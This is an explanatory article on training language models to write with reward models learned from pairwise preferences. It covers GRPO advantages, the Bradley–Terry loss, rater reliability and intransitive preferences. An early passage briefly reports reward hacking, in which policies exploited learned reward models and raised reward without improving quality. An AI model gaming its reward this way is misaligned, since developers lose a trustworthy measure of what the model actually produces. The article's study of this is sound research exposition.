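# Pairwise preference reward models for reinforcement learning on open-ended writing

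## How a language model is trained to write with a learned reward

A reward model evaluates texts, and its output serves as the reward when developers train another language model by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, generates responses to prompts. The training algorithm then makes high-reward responses more likely and low-reward ones less likely. For stories, essays and letters, the reward usually comes from a model trained on pairwise labels. Each label records which of two texts written for the same prompt a human or machine rater preferred.

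A language model can be trained on mathematics and code without a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes the usual method. For a maths problem with a definite answer, the policy must put its final answer in a box, and a program compares it with the known answer. For a programming problem, the program runs the code against test cases. Writing longer or more confident prose doesn't change the result. Researchers call these tasks verifiable. The DeepSeek team used no learned reward models for them because it had seen policies exploit such models in large training runs, raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure, which is known as reward hacking.

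A program can count the words in a ghost story, but it can't check the story against a correct answer, because there isn't one, and two good ghost stories may have nothing in common. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a spectrum with mathematics and code at one end, question answering with looser answers in the middle, and creative writing and long conversations at the "non-verifiable" end, where quality depends on human preference. Judgements of quality at that end are still not arbitrary. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank model outputs on a broad mix of requests, nearly half of them for free-form text. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A model can learn from that level of agreement, though it is a much less reliable guide than an answer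 key.

DeepSeek trained its first attempt, R1-Zero, only on tasks with rule-based checks, and reports that this narrow training hurt the model's writing. For the final model, DeepSeek added a reward model trained on 66,000 preference pairs to cover general requests.

Learning a reward from choices predates its use in training models to write. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. About an hour of answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward formula. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected nearly 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred even their smaller trained model's summaries to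 human-written ones 61% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to customers' requests to OpenAI's models, including requests for short stories. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that needs less computation, for mathematics. From 2025, several groups trained models to write by combining GRPO or a close relative with language-model judges. Jia and colleagues at Alibaba were followed by *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *POLARIS* (2026), which deals with long stories.

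### One training step

Suppose the prompt is for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home, an example from Ouyang and colleagues. The policy writes several stories for this prompt. Each story is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. They differ because the policy draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, while *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 per step.

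The reward model now gives each story a score. Usually this score covers the whole text, with no separate scores for the opening or the last line.

A reward of 7 means little on its own, since the algorithm needs to know whether 7 is good for this prompt. The older algorithm that OpenAI used, proximal policy optimization (PPO), answers with a second network, the value model, which estimates how much reward to expect. That network is typically about as large as the policy and takes up a great deal of memory. It is also hard to train, because it must make an estimate at every token while the reward arrives only at the end of the text. GRPO drops the value model and lets the average reward of the group stand for what to expect. The advantage of rollout *i* in a group of *G*, meaning the signed number that sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that rollout, is

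$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

where *r* is the rollout's own reward and the standard deviation measures how widely the group's rewards spread.

Suppose the policy writes four stories about the bear and the reward model gives them 6, 7, 7 and 8. The mean is 7, so the differences from it are −1, 0, 0 and 1. The average of their squares is 0.5, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.71. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If the rewards had been 7.0, 7.1, 7.1 and 7.2, the differences and the standard deviation would both be a tenth as large, so the advantages would be the same.

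| Story | Reward, first case | Advantage | Reward, second case | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −1.41 | 7.0 | −1.41 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 7.1 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7.1 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 1.41 | 7.2 | 1.41 |

These figures follow the convention in *Creative Priming* (2026), which averages the squared differences over all *G* rollouts. Dividing by *G* − 1 instead, as statisticians often do, would give ±1.22 in both cases. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate, along with group size and the variety of the rewards. Implementations tend to add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards in a group are identical.

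Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, therefore changes nothing, apart from the effect of the tiny constant. This suits a reward learned from choices, because choices show which text is better but don't fix the zero point of the scale. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards for this reason, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The shift would make no difference with GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* argues that GRPO suits reward models because they typically learn from comparisons between outputs for the same question, and GRPO also compares such outputs.

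The drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that a difference of a tenth of a point can affect the update as much as a difference of a whole point. If the four stories are about equally good and the reward model's small differences are noise, that noise affects the update as much as a real difference in quality would. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) makes the related objection that the division gives some prompts more weight than others, depending on how widely their rewards spread. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that dividing by a very small standard deviation can make training unstable. A variant called Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, which would leave advantages of −1, 0, 0, 1 in the first case and −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 in the second. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups whose standard deviation is zero, since every advantage in them is also zero.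 Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation is exactly the size of the training update. The proof as it stands does not apply to story scores, which can take values between right and wrong.

With the advantages in hand, the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights. The tokens of story D become more probable and those of story A less so, while B and C exert no push at all. Every token in a story carries the same advantage, so a limp opening shares the credit for a strong ending, and only over many groups can the two come apart. For each token the algorithm also tracks a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the story. The quantity it maximises is

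$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

in which "clip" holds ρ inside a band around 1. If ε is 0.2, say, a token from story D earns nothing more once it is 1.2 times as likely as it was when the policy wrote it. The band matters because teams get several updates out of one set of texts. For *DeepSeek-R1* the policy produced 8,192 texts at a time and the team split them into 16 batches, so by the last batch the policy had already changed fifteen times since writing them.

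The KL penalty completes the step. It charges the policy for drifting away from the model it started from, and takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted the charge from the reward itself:

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{text})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{text})}$$

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the text, π_start is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A summary loses part of its reward if the trained policy gives it a much higher probability than the starting model does. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from settling on one way of writing and to keep its texts similar to those the reward model was trained on. GRPO puts the penalty in the overall objective instead of the reward,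 so that it doesn't complicate the calculation of the advantages.

Researchers have not settled on how strong the KL penalty should be. *DeepSeekMath* set its weight, β, at 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* set it at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *AgentMath* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration, and *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) allows for a β of zero in story training. The case for omitting the penalty looks weaker for writing than for mathematics. A program that checks an answer against a key gives the same result however odd the surrounding text becomes, but a learned reward model may be unreliable on texts unlike those it was trained on. Wei and colleagues keep the penalty when training for creative writing and credit it with preserving fluency.

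### What "pairwise" can refer to

Researchers use the word "pairwise" for three parts of this process, and a system may have any one of them without the others. The labels are pairwise when raters chose between two texts. The judge is pairwise when a model reads two texts at once and picks the better one. The reward is pairwise when a rollout is scored by comparing it with another rollout.

| System | Labels from choices? | Judge reads two texts at once? | Reward from comparing rollouts? |
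|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | yes | no | no |
| Ouyang and colleagues | yes, from rankings | no | no |
| Jia and colleagues, baseline | yes | no | no |
| Jia and colleagues, main system | yes | yes | yes |
| Wei and colleagues | yes | yes | yes |

The "no" entries in the first three rows surprise people. Stiennon and colleagues trained a scalar reward model, which takes one text and outputs one number. During its training, the model scores both summaries in a pair separately, and the algorithm widens the gap in favour of the one the rater chose (under the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between the two scores matters). After that training, the reward model scores each text the policy writes on its own. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and their model also scores a single text. *Enhancing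 Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classifies reward models by their output, so it counts a scalar model as pointwise even if all its training labels were choices between two texts.

Notation can make it harder to tell whether a reward model scores one response or compares two. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the formula for the helpfulness reward shows two responses as inputs, as though the model compared them, but the text describes a model trained with a pairwise loss and a head that predicts scalar scores. Together, they suggest a scalar reward model trained on pairwise labels.

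GRPO subtracts the group mean from each story's score after the judge has scored the stories. This compares the scores, but it doesn't make the reward pairwise. In *POLARIS*, for example, the reward involves no training on preference pairs. A leading language model scores stories against a rubric (a written list of criteria), and GRPO then works on those scores. In the main system of Jia and colleagues, the judge itself compares rollouts. It reads each rollout next to another picked at random from the same group, and the rollout receives +1 if it wins and −1 if it doesn't.

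Keeping the three meanings apart also helps in interpreting their experiment. The baseline is a scalar reward model with GRPO, trained on about 200,000 preference pairs. The main system's judge was trained on roughly 10,000 writing pairs filtered from the same collection. Both systems use pairwise labels, so a difference in their results isn't evidence for or against collecting choices. The difference could come from the judge that reads two texts, the reward that compares rollouts, or the selection of the training data, because all three changed at once.

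## Choosing between two texts and scoring one

Developers ask raters to choose between two texts instead of scoring each one because an 8 out of 10 from one person may mean the same as a 5 from another. A choice shows which text the rater thinks is better but not by how much. Scores of 8 and 3 from the same rater would show both.

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the American psychologist Louis Thurstone set out how to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting from comparisons alone. He proposed that an observer's reaction to each specimen varies a little from one occasion to the next, and that the observer picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. Choices become more consistent as the difference in quality grows, so a researcher can estimate the size of the difference from the proportion of times each specimen is chosen. In *The Measurement of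 Value*, Thurstone later called the unit "frankly subjective" but pointed out that the method's consistency can be checked. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the simplest version of the law predicts that they will prefer A to C about 91% of the time, which can be tested against their actual choices.

The argument for collecting training labels as choices rather than scores has three premises: raters share no common scale; a choice cancels each rater's own scale, because the rater applies it to both texts; and training needs only the differences between texts, so losing the scale does no harm.

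Suppose a generous rater and a strict rater read the same two stories.

| Rater | Story A | Story B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 8 | 7 | A |
| Strict | 5 | 4 | A |

Both think A is better. But if the strict rater scores only A and the generous rater scores only B, the records show 5 for A and 7 for B, and a reward model trained on them learns the wrong order. Either rater, asked to choose, picks A. In symbols, if a rater's score is the text's quality *q* plus a personal offset *b*, then

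$$(q_A + b) - (q_B + b) = q_A - q_B$$

and the offset drops out. A choice survives worse distortions too. A rater who squeezes every story into the range from 6 to 7 still picks the same winner, as long as better stories get higher numbers.

The example slightly overstates the weakness of scores, though. The order reversed because each rater scored only one of the stories. If each had scored both, the difference between the two scores would have been 1 for both raters. Developers who want scores can therefore have every rater score both texts, or correct for each rater's habits afterwards. Both remedies work only if each rater's scale stays the same.

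### How steady a rater's scale is

In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowd workers rate 3,207 English words and short phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). They showed 180 of the terms to the same workers twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. In 37% of cases the worker gave a different rating the second time, and the average change was 1.27 points. Longer gaps produced more changes.

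These workers still agreed on the general order of the terms. A typical worker's ratings correlated at 0.9 with the average of everyone else's. That doesn't show they shared a scale, because correlation ignores constant offsets, so the generous and strict raters in the example correlate perfectly.

People and machines also use the same scale differently. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for answers written by a small language model. Human raters gave a large share of the answers a 7, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a 7 to fewer than 5% of them. The claim that raters lack a common scale is well supported, and because a single rater's scores also drift, the problem is harder to correct than a fixed offset would be.

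### Whether people choose by comparing scores

Asking raters to choose between two texts removes the effect of each rater's private scoring scale only if they judge the same thing when choosing as when scoring. Bansal and colleagues checked this on 500 pairs of answers by comparing people's direct choices with the order implied by their scores. The two matched for only 40.6% of the pairs. Most of the mismatches were pairs that raters called equal under one method but not the other. Raters reversed their preference in 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of those in which they preferred one answer under both methods.

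Some of these reversals are probably ordinary disagreement, because the researchers collected scores and choices independently. Others seem to come from whether people were asked to choose or to score. In one case, people choosing between two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. People who scored the answers singly marked the dense one down for its density and for straying from the instructions. Perhaps raters focus on the differences when they compare two texts, but check a text against the prompt when they score it alone.

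*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) removed part of this problem by having the same people score and compare answers. Raters read two answers to a prompt, scored each on a five-point scale for helpfulness and several other qualities, and then said which was better and how strongly they preferred it. Their choices and helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90, but when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to separate two decent stories that both deserve a 3. A finer scale might separate them, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad warn that it can overwhelm raters and make them less consistent.

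### Experiments on reliability

An old objection to choices is that they must be worse than scores because they carry less information. A choice carries at most one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, while a score out of 100 can take a hundred values. Anyone with the scores can work out the choices, and this conversion can't add information (a theorem called the data processing inequality).

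Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, replied that the theorem covers choices derived from scores, and that people don't choose that way. They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned each person to score the items or to choose between pairs of them. They then converted the scores into choices and compared the two groups' error rates.

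| Task | Error, choosing | Error, scoring | Median time, choosing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
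| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so for those tasks "error" means the rate at which people disagreed. Choosing had a lower error rate than scoring in every task. The margin was smallest for taglines, the task closest to creative writing, which people judged on originality, clarity and relevance. That margin was two percentage points with roughly fifty people in each group, which is weak evidence.

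People got through the ten taglines faster by choosing between pairs than by scoring each one, but each choice took longer than each score. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed six of the experiments, and its response totals work out at five choices per person in the ten-item tasks. A choice between two taglines therefore took about 50 seconds, and a score for one tagline about 34.

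The same reanalysis found stronger evidence for the more subjective tasks, such as taglines, that direct choices differ from choices derived from scores. But the number of responses per task ranged from 388 to 1,000, so stronger evidence doesn't necessarily mean a bigger difference.

Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of five people at a time to estimate the true values in three of the tasks. Choices gave a better rank order than scores in all three, though scores came marginally closer to the true counts of spelling mistakes. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows theoretically that choices give more accurate estimates when they are sufficiently less noisy than scores, and that the threshold doesn't depend on the number of items or judgements. Shah and colleagues advise measuring both kinds of noise on a few items with known answers before deciding which method to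 use. Stories don't have known answers, so a team training a model to write can't follow that advice directly.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad found a clearer advantage when they compared ratings with best–worst scaling, in which a worker sees four terms and picks the most positive and the most negative. Those two answers give the order of every pair except the middle two, which is five of the six possible pairs. They split the judgements at random into two halves, made a ranking from each half and measured the correlation between the rankings. It was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", it was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

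If the advantage keeps growing as the material gets harder, it should be large for whole stories, but this extrapolates from phrases of a few words. The comparison also counts rating a single term as one annotation, and reading four terms and answering two questions as one annotation too. The researchers did not measure the difference in effort.

Examiners have tried pairwise comparisons on longer work. Whitehouse and Pollitt describe one method, adaptive comparative judgement, in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*. A judge sees two pieces of students' work and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns many such decisions into a scale. The method is "adaptive" because the software uses earlier results to decide which pieces to pair next. In *Student Peer Assessment Using Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Demonacos, Ellis and Barber cite claims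 of reliability above 0.93, against 0.6 to 0.7 for conventional marking, but add that the assessment researcher Tom Bramley disputes the higher figure.

Critics say adaptive pairing can inflate the reliability figure, which estimates how much of the spread in the final scale reflects real differences rather than error. If the software pairs pieces with similar records, a piece that wins early by luck is then compared with other early winners, and may never be compared with the weaker pieces that would have exposed the luck. These lucky wins widen the scale, and the added spread is mistaken for differences in quality. Even a sound figure from examinations would apply poorly to reward models, because examiners compare each piece many times, while a typical preference dataset compares a given pair once.

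Bansal and colleagues found that studies which both train and test with choices are also biased towards choices over scores. They trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. People then compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. When people judged by choosing, the base model won 33.9% of the time, picks by the score-trained model won 39.2% and picks by the choice-trained model won 45.1%. When people judged by scoring, the gains were almost equal, at 5 points for the score-trained model and 4.3 for the choice-trained model.

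### What a choice leaves out

Training needs only the differences between texts written for the same prompt, but a choice between two texts gives the direction of a difference and not its size. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that the size matters once a policy has to serve more than one prompt. Their proof roughly uses two policies that differ on only two prompts, where one policy writes the better condolence letter and the other writes the better limerick. Two developers agree on which letter and which limerick is better, but one cares more about letters and the other about limericks. Their choices are identical, so any training method that uses only choices must produce the same policy for both developers, and that policy will be wrong for one of them.

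Repeated choices can recover some of this information, since people choose more consistently when the gap is wide, and Thurstone's method infers distances from that consistency. But Thurstone says in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that his law ideally applies to one observer who judges each pair several hundred times. Even unlimited repetition wouldn't always show how wide the gap is. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both choices would be about equally consistent, though the medical one matters far more.

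To fix this, they ask raters how much money an improvement would be worth. Five raters answered this question, using hypothetical money, for more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and reported that it took about 6 to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. In a small test, raters compared whole policies that differed on three prompts. A method trained on the amounts picked the policy they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for a method trained only on choices.

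The results of full training are more mixed. On new pairs, the model trained on amounts identified the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, and the model trained on choices did so 51.1% of the time. When each pair was weighted by its value in money, the model trained on amounts led by about four points. On pairs where another language model judged the difference to be one of style, the model trained on choices was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the model trained on amounts. Whitfill and Slocum consider this a sensible trade-off because they regard style as less important, but it could be a bad one for someone training a model to write stories.

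Even if the labels record how much better one text is than the other, standard GRPO may discard that information when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Dr. GRPO would keep it because it omits that division.

Asking raters how strongly they prefer the winner is a cheaper way to record the size of the gap between two texts. Wang and colleagues offered "slightly better", "better" and "much better", and trained several reward models on the same prompts and answers. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. A model trained only on which answer won scored 91.5%, one that gave strong preferences more weight scored 92.7%, and one trained on helpfulness scores reached 93.0%. Training this last model further on the weighted preferences raised its result to 93.7%.

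So scores worked about as well as pairwise choices when the same careful raters supplied both. These raters saw both answers while scoring, which may have made their scores more consistent. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, so the result is only indirect evidence about fiction.

A plain choice also cannot record that both texts are bad. Raters who pick the better of two bad ghost stories produce the same label as raters who pick the better of two good ones. Wang and colleagues added an option for "neither response is valid", but they left those judgements out of the training data, just as Bansal and colleagues left out ties. A reward model trained this way learns which text is better but not whether either is acceptable, so GRPO will encourage the best of four stories even when all four are bad.

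Comparing texts written for different prompts can put the prompts on a common scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that such comparisons trained better reward models than comparisons within a prompt, especially when the answers to a prompt were similar. The paper used another reward model in place of human judgement to measure this, so the result does not show whether people can sensibly compare texts as different as a limerick and a condolence letter.

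### How often people agree about writing

Asking raters to choose between two texts removes differences in how they use a scoring scale, but not differences in taste. Bansal and colleagues report 62.7% agreement between one rater and the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, compared with 73% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors. Wang and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their raw preferences reached 0.489, rising to 0.878 after they dropped outlying judgements, tasks on which raters were far apart, and tasks with no clear winner. Filtering like this gives a reward model cleaner labels but removes the cases on which readers differ.

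An agreement rate of 73% doesn't mean that a reward model can match people only 73% of the time. Suppose that for every pair a share *p* of raters prefers the same text. Two raters drawn at random agree when both are in the majority or both are in the minority, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$$

which gives a *p* of about 0.84. A reward model that always sided with the majority would match a single rater's choice 84% of the time. The other 16% may be mistakes, or they may come from readers who want a different kind of story, and the label looks the same either way.

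When people choose between two answers to a subjective request, taste seems to account for much of the choice. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) studied 10,794 votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. They kept creative and everyday prompts that didn't call for technical accuracy, and creative writing was the largest category. Visitors picked a winner 78.8% of the time, but two annotators who reviewed 50 of the comparisons found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them.

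The team then had a language model suggest reasons for preferring each answer. These reasons are guesses, since the visitors didn't explain their votes. They showed no overall difference between winners and losers, as some visitors wanted length and detail while others wanted brevity. Seven existing reward models predicted the visitors' choices only 60 to 69% of the time on average, although the best of them scored 84% on a benchmark weighted towards correctness.

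The people in these studies were mostly crowd workers, contractors and website visitors, so the figures are weak evidence of how editors or novelists would choose. Pooling their choices can also produce a cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single set of scores can reproduce.

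## The Bradley–Terry reward: a number learned from choices

Most reward models turn choices into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Like Thurstone's law, it assumes that every text has a hidden strength and that raters' choices reflect this strength imperfectly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) begins with strengths *p*, which must be positive. A rater picks text A over text B with probability

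$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

so if A is twice as strong as B, raters pick it two times out of three. A neural network can output negative numbers too, so developers write each strength as *e* to the power of a reward *r*. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of A then gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

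Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

Suppose a reward model scores story A at 1.2 and story B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that about 69% of raters will choose A.

Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's law make similar predictions. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, Thurstone's law predicts that they will prefer A to C about 91% of the time. Bradley–Terry multiplies the two odds of 3 to 1 to get 9 to 1, or 90%.

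### How choices train the model

Developers usually start with a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number. The network takes the prompt and the text as input, and its output at the last token is the reward. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the standard method discards the outputs at all earlier tokens during training and use.

Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into something to minimise. For one pair, with *w* for the chosen text and *l* for the rejected one, the loss is

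$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

If the rater chose story A in the example, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater chose B, which the model gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss is 1.17.

The slope of the loss determines how strongly each pair pushes the two rewards apart. Its size equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice.

| Chosen reward minus rejected reward | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss | Strength of the push |
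|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Once the model has a pair clearly in the right order, that pair hardly affects it any more. The pairs that affect it most are those it ranks opposite to their labels, followed by pairs with similar scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as a way of concentrating on hard examples, though it places the largest effect on pairs with similar scores. Some of the disagreements with labels are the model's mistakes and others come from careless labelling, and the loss treats them alike. This may be part of why Bradley–Terry training is sensitive to noisy labels, as *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) reports in its work on subjective tasks. Developers usually go through the data only once, to keep the model from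 memorising it.

### Why a 3 on one prompt isn't a 3 on another

Adding 100 to both rewards in the example gives 101.2 and 100.4. The difference is still 0.8, so the prediction and the loss stay the same. Because the two texts in a training pair normally answer the same prompt, developers could add a different constant for each prompt without changing the loss on any pair. So a ghost story and a condolence letter that both get a reward of 3 aren't necessarily equally good, and a reward of 0 doesn't mark the line between acceptable and bad.

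One network scores all the prompts, so the constant it adds to each prompt's scores won't be random, but the labels don't correct it. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares scoring all prompts this way to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. GRPO avoids the problem because it subtracts the mean reward of each prompt's rollouts. The problem does affect a developer who keeps every text that scores above 3, whatever the prompt.

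Pairs that share a response but differ in the prompt can link the rewards for different prompts. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains judges of generated images partly on pairs that share one image and differ in the prompt. The aim was to make the reward model check whether the image matched the prompt, since models trained on ordinary pairs could choose correctly by picking the nicer-looking image. Such pairs also compare rewards across prompts, which limits the constants that can be added to each prompt's rewards without changing the fit to the data. The equivalent for writing would be to show one letter with two requests and record which request it answers.

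### How disagreement sets the size of a difference

Under the Bradley–Terry model, as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) explains, the share of raters who prefer A equals the logistic function of the difference in rewards. Turning this around gives the difference that fits a given share *s*:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln \frac{s}{1-s}$$

The reward difference between A and B is 0 if raters split evenly, 0.8 if 69% prefer A, 2.2 if 90% do and 4.6 if 99% do. Training moves the model's predicted win rates towards those in the data, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. If everyone prefers A, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference minimizes it.

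The formula needs the share of raters who prefer one text to the other, but most pairs have only one label. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that chess has many more games than players, whereas preference data has roughly as many texts as comparisons. The reward model therefore has to estimate the share by generalising from similar pairs. If raters picked the story with livelier dialogue in 69 of 100 otherwise similar pairs, the model can learn that livelier dialogue adds about 0.8 to the reward.

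A large difference in reward therefore means only that few raters would disagree about which text is better, as in Whitfill and Slocum's example of a spelling mistake. A strange, ambitious story that half of readers love and half dislike gets the same reward as the conventional story it is compared with. Reward models trained this way will tend to give the largest reward differences for faults that everyone notices and the smallest for matters of taste.

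Developers who have asked raters how strongly they prefer the winner can put the answer into the loss. Meta did this for its language model Llama 2 by subtracting a margin *m* from the difference:

$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

If raters gave the chosen text a 5 and the rejected one a 2, the margin is 3. For rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, adding this margin raises the loss from 0.37 to 2.31, and training keeps pushing the rewards apart long after it would otherwise have slowed. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing smaller gains as it scaled up, and according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no version of the margin has become standard. *Act-Adaptive Margin* still considers the distance between two answers essential and warns that ignoring it can lead to overfitting on noisy data.

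Picking the best of several texts only requires rewards that put them in the correct order, but GRPO also depends on the size of the differences between rewards. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that a reward model only needs to get the order right, and proposes training ordinary yes-or-no classifiers as an alternative. In GRPO, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four stories give the third an advantage of 0.45, so training encourages it. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 10 keep the same order but raise the mean to 4, which gives the third story an advantage of −0.28, so training discourages it.

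### Three readers and three drafts

Bradley–Terry rewards imply that preferences are transitive. If A has a higher reward than B, and B has a higher reward than C, then A has a higher reward than C. But the combined preferences of a group of readers can be intransitive even when each reader's own preferences are transitive.

| Reader | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
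| 3 | C | A | B |

Readers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, readers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and readers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is two to one.

Suppose a developer collects every reader's choice on every pair and fits the rewards to them. Each draft takes part in six choices and wins three. The best Bradley–Terry fit makes each draft's expected number of wins equal its actual number, so all the drafts get equal rewards. The fitted model then predicts a 50% chance for every pair, although one draft in each pair wins 67% of the choices. Its average loss is 0.69, the same as for a coin toss.

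The three readers have strong and opposite tastes, but the rewards would be the same if all three had found the drafts equally good and chosen at random. Because the rewards are equal, GRPO could learn nothing from these drafts.

The result also depends on which pairs the developer collects. If there were no choices between A and C, the fitted rewards would put A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. The model would predict that 80% of readers prefer A to C, when two thirds prefer C. Leaving out a different pair would give a different draft the highest reward.

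*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar case to show how unstable the outcome can be. To adapt it to the three readers, suppose 34% of the public share reader 1's taste, 33% share reader 2's and 33% share reader 3's. A now gets a slightly higher reward than B or C. A policy that maximises the reward without a KL penalty will write only drafts like A, though 66% of the public prefer C to A. If the extra 1% had reader 2's taste instead, the policy would write only drafts like B.

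The example is invented, so it shows that cycles can happen but not how often they occur among readers of stories. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also treats them as a real possibility, which score-based models rule out by assumption. Tastes can also disappear from the rewards without any cycle. If two thirds of readers like plain prose and one third like ornate prose, plain prose gets the higher reward, and a policy maximises its reward by writing only plain prose.

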